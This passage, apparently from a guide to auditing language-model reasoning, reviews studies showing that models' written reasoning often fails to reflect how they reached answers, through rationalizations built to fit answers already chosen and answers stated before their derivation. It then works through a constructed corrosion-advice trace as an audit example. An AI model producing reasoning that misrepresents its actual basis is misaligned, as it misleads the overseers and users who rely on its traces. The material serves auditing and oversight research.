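| Model and test | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
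| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS.

*Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire's account of its own study, gives an example of each pattern. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the options several times, although the probe already predicted the answer with high confidence. On a question about printing in Python, the probe at first predicted an answer that fits Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question concerned Python 3, and the answer changed in both the text and the probe's prediction.

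Remarks that signal a change of mind, such as "Wait", were about half as common per step in traces where the probe was confident throughout. They may therefore reflect real uncertainty in the trace as a whole. But they didn't consistently come just before or after a shift in the probe's estimate, so an auditor can't use a particular "Wait" to tell when a change of mind happened.

The rest of the trace can still be useful after an early answer, because the model may be checking a first guess that occasionally turns out wrong. But the checking often changed little. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, it used 67.7% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 96.7% of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it used 33.4% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

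Within the R1 family, larger models' answers to the MMLU-Redux questions were readable earlier. This helps explain why larger models resisted interference in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, since they may have known more of the answers.

### Removing the trace's influence

Information that a probe can read is not necessarily information that the model uses. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, therefore intervened directly. They replaced the hidden states at the trace's tokens with matched ones from a run without a trace, and measured how much the log-probability of a reference answer fell. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random tokens elsewhere. If *D* is the fall for the trace and *C* the fall for the control, the trace's influence is

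(*D* − *C*) / (*D* + *C*)

with negative results counted as zero. If the fall is 3 for the trace and 1 for the control, the influence is 2/4 = 0.5.

The two general-knowledge questions scored 0. Three arithmetic problems scored 0, 0.08 and 0.13, and three logic problems scored 0, 0.37 and 0.56. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that answers often bypass the trace, but this evidence is thin. The test used only eight items and a model with only half a billion weights. Even with the trace intact, the model gave each reference answer a probability below one in 200,000, so the test measured changes in the probability of text the model would almost never have written. A score of 0 can also mean that the control did as much damage as the intervention.

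### Opposite questions with the same answer

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for rationalization without editing anything. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer should be yes. Each model answered every question ten times.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and no again when asked the reverse. Its first trace reasoned correctly from the hemispheres, but its second stated that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense. Either trace might seem plausible on its own, but together they suggest that the model generated the argument to fit the answer.

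The researchers flagged a pair of questions only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on that type of question, and its errors followed that lean. These conditions rule out most random errors. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of flagged pairs, at 13.5%. DeepSeek R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget had 0.04%, or two pairs.

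These rates are low partly because the researchers removed ambiguous questions, which had raised the figures in earlier versions of the paper to between 3.2% and 19.6%. The rates also include only cases where a bias led to wrong answers, so a model that settles on the right answer first and justifies it afterwards would not be counted.

Another possible explanation is that a question's wording affects which facts the model recalls. In the typical model, 52% of the flagged pairs involved inconsistent facts but no change of argument, which may fit this explanation. In 18%, the model used the same facts and changed only its argument, so differences in recall can't explain those pairs.

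### Counts that don't come from the counting

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count the identical items in long rows. In 434 (62%) of the 697 failed reasoning traces they examined, a reader could not derive the model's answer from the visible reasoning. Some of these traces described a counting method without carrying it out, and some contradicted the answer.

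That share includes more than post-hoc explanation. In 140 of the 697 traces, the model kept rechecking until it ran out of tokens, and in another 55 the answer never reached the final response. Some providers supplied summaries, which may have left out the counting. The clearest cases of post-hoc explanation are 57 traces in which the model named a number first and then wrote only checks that agreed with it.

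Of 80 correct answers for more items than the model could usually count, 30 also came without a completed count. One model stopped its tally at 93, wrote that it would settle on 198, and was right. An auditor would have to call 198 unsupported by that trace, even though a recount would confirm it.

### Arithmetic worked out as the model writes

The best evidence for faithful traces comes from Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They gave models small problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". The models wrote the steps B = 5, A = 1 + 5 and A = 6, in that order.

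The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable, position and layer. Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing its trace for problems of this form, the best probes identified B 50.5% of the time and A only 17.9%. While the model wrote the trace, both figures rose to at least 97%. The pattern was similar in nine models with up to 34 billion weights.

They then copied hidden states from a different problem into the model. Replacing the hidden states from the trace often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, while replacing those from the question had little effect. Each step depended mainly on the most recent line containing the value it needed. The model therefore seems to have calculated B, written it down and then used the written value.

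The probes alone would leave some doubt, since a simple probe can miss information. In Boppana and colleagues' study, simple probes did hardly better than chance where more elaborate ones succeeded. But the copying experiment, which doesn't rely on probes, supports the same conclusion.

Kudo and colleagues limit their conclusion to this controlled setting. The problems used single digits, the prompt included three worked examples in the required format, and the models solved nearly all of them. Traces about history or medicine can include far more remarks that don't affect the answer.

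### Which tasks favour which result

These findings conflict less than they first seem to, because the tasks differ:

| Feature of the task | Written steps probably matter | Written steps may not matter |
|---|---|---|
| What the answer needs | Several steps that depend on one another | One remembered fact |
| The model's first guess | Weak | Strong, or biased by the wording |
| Intermediate results | The model can write them down and find them again | Nothing ties a note to its place, as in a row of identical items |

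The café's bill has most of the features in the middle column, unless the model has memorized the exercise. A large model might also do such a short calculation before writing anything. The written steps are less likely to have produced the advice about the bakery's queue, because a model could easily favour "yes" from the start and then look for an analogy.

A question's difficulty only partly indicates whether the written steps produced the answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers stay the same with or without a trace mostly when the model already has a strong belief, but that unfaithfulness is more likely when its belief is weak. An easy question may therefore produce a redundant trace, while a hard one may produce a trace that omits what decided the answer. Correctness isn't a reliable indicator either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*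 (2026) found that less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain, but not consistently more often wrong.

Traces can also help even when their meaning matters little, as the dummy text did in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares a trace to mumbling to jog one's memory, while Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons as a human would. The researchers interviewed for the essay agree that findings on small open models may not apply to the leading ones. Outsiders can't easily check because companies keep the leading models' workings private.

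### What an auditor can conclude from each kind of record

An auditor with a full trace can judge the support for every written claim and, if the model allows edits, test whether a step affects the answer. In the bakery trace, the auditor could change "a baker's dozen is thirteen" to "a baker's dozen is twelve", delete everything after it and let the model continue. An answer of €17.76 would show that the model used the altered line. If the model still answers €19.24, the new text may show why. An explicit correction means that the model detected the error, while a return to the old total without comment suggests that the answer came from somewhere else. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses planted errors in the same way.

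Such a test covers only the step the auditor changed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* that, without an intervention, even a close match between the trace and the model's internal concepts is not enough to show that the written steps produced the answer.

If a provider shows only a summary of the trace, an auditor can still check the claims in it, but steps missing from the summary may have been in the original, and their order may have changed. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that hidden traces were about five times as long as their summaries, and that 9 of 18 hidden traces on competition maths stated the answer before deriving it. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, did not score summaries because they were often empty and possibly unfaithful.

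In March 2026, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral provided their models' raw reasoning, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish theirs, Quanta Magazine reports. For its unit distance result, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. The summary can help a mathematician follow the proof, but it isn't a record of how the model found it.

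If there is no trace, an auditor can still check the answer against sources, calculations or experiments. To find out how the model reached the answer, the auditor has to test its behaviour, for example by editing the problem or reversing the question. The auditor could ask in one conversation whether letting customers in a few at a time would serve more people per hour, and in another whether it would serve fewer. If the model said yes to both, at least one answer didn't come from a consistent argument.

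An auditor can also ask the model to explain its answer afterwards. A correct derivation would support the answer, but the auditor should still leave the answer's origin "undecided" because the model wrote the derivation after answering.

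## A worked audit from trace to report

An engineer tells a model that a steel water pipe has a 2 mm wall and corrodes at 0.10 mm a year at 25 °C. The engineer asks how long the pipe will last in water at 45 °C and whether there is a cheap way to make it last longer. The trace reads: "The pipe corrodes at 0.10 mm a year at 25 °C. Corrosion doubles with every 10 °C, so at 45 °C the pipe will lose 0.40 mm a year, and a 2 mm wall will last five years. Vitamin C protects cut fruit from oxygen, so adding it to the water would halve corrosion and double the pipe's life."

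This is a constructed example. No model wrote the trace and the pipe doesn't exist, but the sources below are real. The labelling sequence gives eight claims:

| No. | Claim | Stated support | First label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pipe corrodes at 0.10 mm a year at 25 °C | The engineer's message | Recited fact |
| 2 | Its wall is 2 mm thick | The engineer's message | Recited fact |
| 3 | Corrosion doubles with every 10 °C | None | Recited fact |
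| 4 | At 45 °C the pipe corrodes at 0.40 mm a year | 1, 3 | Applied conclusion |
| 5 | At 45 °C the wall lasts five years | 2, 4 | Applied conclusion |
| 6 | Vitamin C protects cut fruit from oxygen | None | Recited fact |
| 7 | Adding vitamin C to the water would halve corrosion | 6 | Novel inference |
| 8 | Adding it would double the pipe's life | 7 | Applied conclusion |

### The doubling rule

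The arithmetic is correct. Going from 25 to 45 °C takes two steps of 10 °C, so 0.10 doubles to 0.20 and then to 0.40, and 2 / 0.40 = 5.

The rule itself needs a source. It resembles a familiar rule of thumb for chemical reactions in general, but the figure for corrosion is less definite. DOE's *Factors Affecting General Corrosion Rate*, a page from a 1993 US Department of Energy handbook, gives a doubling for a rise of 20 to 50 °F, or about 11 to 28 °C. If a rise of *d* degrees doubles the rate, the rate at 45 °C is 0.10 × 2^(20/*d*) mm a year:

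| Rise that doubles the rate | Rate at 45 °C | Life of a 2 mm wall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C, as in the trace | 0.40 mm a year | 5 years |
| 11 °C | 0.35 mm a year | 5.7 years |
| 28 °C | 0.16 mm a year | 12 years |

The rule also has conditions. According to DOE's *General Corrosion Summary*, the doubling lasts only until a protective oxide film has finished forming on the metal. According to *UFC 3-570-06* (2003), a US military document on facilities, the corrosion rate of iron in a system open to the air rises up to about 80 °C and then falls. In a closed system, the rate rises almost linearly between about 40 and 160 °C, so no fixed temperature interval doubles it. The 80 °C limit doesn't matter for water at 45 °C, but the film and the type of system do, and the engineer mentioned neither.

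Claim 3 is therefore wrong as a general rule. Nobody has measured this pipe's corrosion rate at 45 °C, so it might still be 0.40 mm a year.

Claim 5 divides the wall's thickness by the corrosion rate to get the pipe's life. This works only if the wall thins evenly, at a steady rate, and the pipe stays usable until nothing is left. But oxygen in water can eat small pits into steel, and a pit can go through the wall while most of it is still thick. Assuming even wear may therefore make the estimate too long, although the trace's doubling rule may make it too short.

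### From fruit to pipes

Claim 7 follows from the fact about fruit only with a bridging assumption, which has four parts:

- Vitamin C removes oxygen from the water in a pipe.
- The pipe's corrosion depends on that oxygen.
- Vitamin C does nothing else to the steel that cancels the benefit.
- The dose cuts corrosion by half.

Chemists call vitamin C ascorbic acid, and boiler engineers call a substance that removes dissolved oxygen an "oxygen scavenger". A search using these terms shows that the idea is decades old. Kelly and Soderquist's 1983 patent, *Method of scavenging dissolved oxygen in steam generating equipment*, describes using erythorbic acid, a close chemical relative of vitamin C. In a power station's boiler, the previous treatment had left 9 to 25 parts per billion of oxygen in the water, while erythorbic acid met the station's limit of 5.

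Christensen and Steimel's 1990 patent, *Oxygen scavenger for boiler water and method of use*, covers a treatment based on vitamin C itself, with a preferred dose of 10 to 20 parts per million. It cites an earlier patent, "Ascorbic acid and stereoisomers as oxygen scavengers for boiler feed water".

The inventors' own tests aren't independent evidence of how well a treatment works, and both patents belonged to chemical companies. But they do show that the link between vitamin C and corrosion was already established engineering, so the auditor should divide claim 7 in two:

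- **7a:** Adding vitamin C to the water would slow corrosion by removing oxygen.
- **7b:** It would cut corrosion by half.

Claim 7a is now an applied conclusion, with conditions to check. Both patents describe neutralising the vitamin C first, whereas the trace suggests adding it plain. Acidic water corrodes steel faster, so a large dose of plain vitamin C, which is an acid, could do harm. Kelly and Soderquist add that the right dose depends on the water's oxygen and acidity, among other things, and that the scavenger works best when it has at least 15 to 20 minutes to act. Vitamin C is also used up as it works, so somebody has to keep adding it.

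Claim 7b remains a novel inference because the search found no rule that gives a reduction of one half. The trace doesn't state a dose either. *L-Ascorbic Acid as an Efficient Green Corrosion Inhibitor of Steel Rebars* (Argiz, Arroyo and colleagues, 2022) tested steel bars in salty mortar with different amounts of vitamin C. The smallest amount reduced corrosion by more than 95% over 240 days, while the largest amounts made it many times faster. Mortar is very different from a water pipe, and even the smallest amount was roughly ten times as concentrated as the preferred boiler dose. Still, the experiment shows that the dose can determine whether vitamin C slows or speeds up corrosion, as well as by how much.

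The search also found a rival explanation. Dan, Rudenko and Dima (2026), in *The Role of Ascorbic Acid Added to Wine in the Corrosion Process*, tested stainless steel in an alcoholic solution with the dissolved oxygen removed. Vitamin C still lowered the corrosion current, by about 62% at the highest dose. They attribute this to a layer of vitamin C on the metal. If the engineer's pipe lasted longer with vitamin C, that alone wouldn't show that removing oxygen was the reason.

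The engineer could settle most of this by hanging weighed pieces of the same steel in the pipe's water, some at 25 °C and others at 45 °C, with and without a measured dose, and weighing them again after a few months. The measured rate would also replace the doubling rule.

### What a rejected claim takes with it

Claim 3 has failed, so the auditor has to decide how to treat the claims after it. One convention is to ignore them. Sun and colleagues had annotators mark only the first error, and *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) keeps a trace only up to its first wrong step. This gives clean data for an experiment, but in the pipe trace it would discard the advice about vitamin C, which doesn't depend on the doubling rule.

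*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, instead marks a later step as wrong if it takes the earlier error as a premise, and gives it the same error type as the original mistake. Claims 4 and 5 would then be factual errors, which rightly avoids attributing them to the arithmetic. But "wrong" is too strong for an audit, because a conclusion can be true even if a premise is false.

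A better procedure uses the dependency graph:

1. Stop using the rejected claim as a premise.
2. Follow the arrows forward and mark every claim that rests on it.
3. Look for other support for each marked claim.
4. If there is none, change the claim's verdict to "undecided", but keep the result of its inference check.
5. If the rejected claim has a corrected version, redo the marked claims with it.

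*Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) describes a similar way for models to repair their answers. The model recomputes only the refuted step and the steps it affects, and treats the others as "unrefuted", which doesn't mean they are true.

In the pipe trace, the auditor marks claims 4 and 5. If the engineer had also measured a rate of 0.40 mm a year at 45 °C, that measurement would still support claim 4, and claim 5 would still follow from claim 4. Without a measurement, the corrected rule gives a life of roughly 6 to 12 years, but only if the wall thins evenly.

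Claim 8 rests on 7b alone, so the failure of claim 3 doesn't affect it. Halving any steady rate *r* doubles the time the wall lasts, since 2 / (*r*/2) is twice 2 / *r*. Claim 8 is easy to mark by mistake because it also concerns the pipe's life. A specific figure, such as "ten years", would have depended on both claim 3 and 7b.

A correction can introduce a new error, so the auditor should check rewritten claims too. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) records a new error as one possible outcome of challenging a claim. Other outcomes are that the claim is kept in a weaker form, stays unchanged or remains unresolved. Claim 3 is kept in a weaker form, with a range instead of 10 °C.

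The finished table is:

| Claim | Final label | Check | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2: rate at 25 °C and wall thickness | Recited facts | Compare with the message | Supported | They match, though nobody has checked the measurements |
| 3: doubling every 10 °C | Recited fact | Look up the rule | Contradicted | The interval varies, and is usually longer |
| 4: 0.40 mm a year | Applied conclusion | Recalculate, check premises | Undecided | Correct arithmetic, but claim 3 failed |
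| 5: five years | Applied conclusion | Recalculate, check conditions | Undecided | Rests on claim 4 and on even wear |
| 6: cut fruit | Recited fact | Skipped | None | Claim 7a now has better support |
| 7a: slower corrosion | Applied conclusion | Search the literature | Conditional | Established for boilers, but this pipe's conditions are unknown |
| 7b: half the corrosion | Novel inference | Search the literature | Undecided | No dose, and no source for the figure |
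| 8: double the life | Applied conclusion | Recalculate | Undecided | Follows from 7b, which is undecided |

### How far to trust a checker

A person can look up every claim in a trace this short. For longer traces, an auditor may need an automatic checker, which will miss some false claims and flag some true ones.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 recited facts are false. A checker that catches 90% of the false facts and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones will raise 90 correct flags and 45 false alarms. Only 90 of its 135 flags, or about 67%, are right. It also passes 865 facts, of which 10 are false. In general, if a share *p* of the facts is false, and the checker catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *a* of the rest, the share of its flags that are right is

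*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

This share drops quickly when errors are rare. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, measured how well language models recognise false citations without looking anything up. Applying the formula to some of their results gives the last two columns:

| Checker | False ones caught | True ones flagged | Flags that are right if 10% are false | If 2% are false |
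|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 5% | 67% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 51% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 39% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 13% | 3% |

Access to databases raised the share of false citations that GPT-5.1 caught from 83.7% to 96.7%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 41.1% to 47.8%. The model tended to flag a citation as soon as one database lacked it, although real papers are often missing from individual databases. The researchers recommend flagging a citation only if several databases lack it or its details conflict with a record.

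Which checker is best depends on how much time a person has to review its flags. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews, which contained 20 known hallucinations. One detector found all 20 but flagged 272 reviews. Claude Opus 4.7 found 85% of the hallucinations, with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, which would be about three wrongly flagged reviews.

Reviewing flagged claims measures only the checker's false alarms. To estimate how many errors it misses, the auditor also has to review some of the claims it passed. Suppose a checker passes 300 claims and a second checker disputes 11 of them. The auditor reviews all 11 and finds five false, then reviews 89 of the other 289 and finds one false. Pooling the results gives 6 in 100, or 6%, which is too high because disputed claims are overrepresented in the sample. Weighting each group by its true size gives (289/300) × (1/89)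 + (11/300) × (5/11), or about 2.7%. The error counts here are invented, but the group sizes come from the cardiology study, which used this method and found that pooling would have overstated its miss rate about threefold.

Small error rates also add up along a chain. If ten steps are each 95% reliable and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 95%, if all ten always occur together. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes that a model may backtrack and correct an earlier mistake, so one bad step doesn't always make the answer wrong.

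Independence matters for repeated checks too, as it did for the bakery's two ovens. If two checkers always miss the same errors, the second catches no additional errors. *VStress* (2026) therefore measures how much checkers' errors overlap instead of assuming independence. An auditor who wants a second opinion should probably get it from a different family of models or from a person.

### Where to spend limited time

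A partial check says less about a long trace than about a short one. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much less. Suppose a text is either free of false claims, with probability *p*, or contains *f* of them among its *n* claims. An auditor checks *b* claims at random and finds nothing wrong. A faulty text passes this check with probability

*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*)

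where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. The probability that a text which passed is free of false claims is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

With *p* = 0.5, *f* = 2 and *b* = 5, a text of 10 claims has *q* = 56/252, or 0.22, and passing raises the probability from 50% to 82%. For a text of 80 claims, passing raises it only to 53%. To reach 80%, the auditor would have to check 5 of the 10 claims in the first text and 40 of the 80 in the second. These figures are for perfect checks, and the auditor would learn less from real ones.

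It also assumes that the auditor picks claims at random, but a dependency graph allows a better choice. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) describes a way of choosing between candidate answers that picks the check with the highest expected value for the effort it takes, and stops when no remaining check is worth the effort. A check's value depends on whether it could change the final choice. In the pipe trace, the auditor should check the doubling rule first, because it takes minutes to look up and the whole estimate of the pipe's life depends on it.

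The first checks often help the most. In *BudgetVerify* (2026), checking selected answers to financial questions brought large gains at first, then diminishing returns as the checks required more resources.

When time is short, an auditor can drop checks in this order:

1. **Tests of origin**, such as searching the training text, unless the question is how the model will do on new problems.
2. **The question of who had an idea first.** The literature search itself may still be worth doing, since it supplied the support for claim 7a.
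3. **Claims that the answer doesn't rest on**, such as abandoned attempts or the fact about fruit.
4. **Second opinions from the same model.**
5. **Famous facts**, unless an error would do serious harm.

An auditor who has to drop some checks should still check the arithmetic, which takes almost no effort, and the conditions of any rule the answer relies on. If somebody is about to act on an assumption, the auditor should drop every other check before dropping the check on that assumption.

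### The report

A reader of the report can't tell a skipped check from a passed one unless the auditor records the difference. In the auditing system that *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) describes, a check that doesn't take place goes into the log as "skipped". If the pipe trace had come from a real model, the report might read:

- **Question:** How long will the pipe last at 45 °C, and is there a cheap way to make it last longer?
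- **Material:** The full trace, with eight claims, judged against sources published by 5 December 2026.
- **Main finding:** Don't plan on five years, or on vitamin C doubling the pipe's life. The trace supports neither figure.
- **Contradicted:** Corrosion doubles with every 10 °C (claim 3). A published rule of thumb gives 11 to 28 °C, with conditions.
- **Conditional:** Vitamin C would slow corrosion (7a), if the dose, acidity and contact time are right.
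- **Undecided:** The rate at 45 °C (4), the life of the wall (5), the reduction by half (7b) and the doubled life (8).
- **What would settle these:** Weighed steel samples in the pipe's own water at both temperatures, with and without a measured dose, and an inspection for pits.
- **Searches made:** "Corrosion rate temperature steel water", "ascorbic acid oxygen scavenger boiler water" and "ascorbic acid steel corrosion". The nearest match is a 1990 patent on vitamin C in boiler water. No source found gives its effect on a pipe like this one.
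- **Skipped:** The fact about cut fruit (6) and all tests of origin.
- **Access lacked:** The water's oxygen content and acidity, whether the system is open to the air, how the engineer measured the 0.10 mm, and the model's weights and training text.
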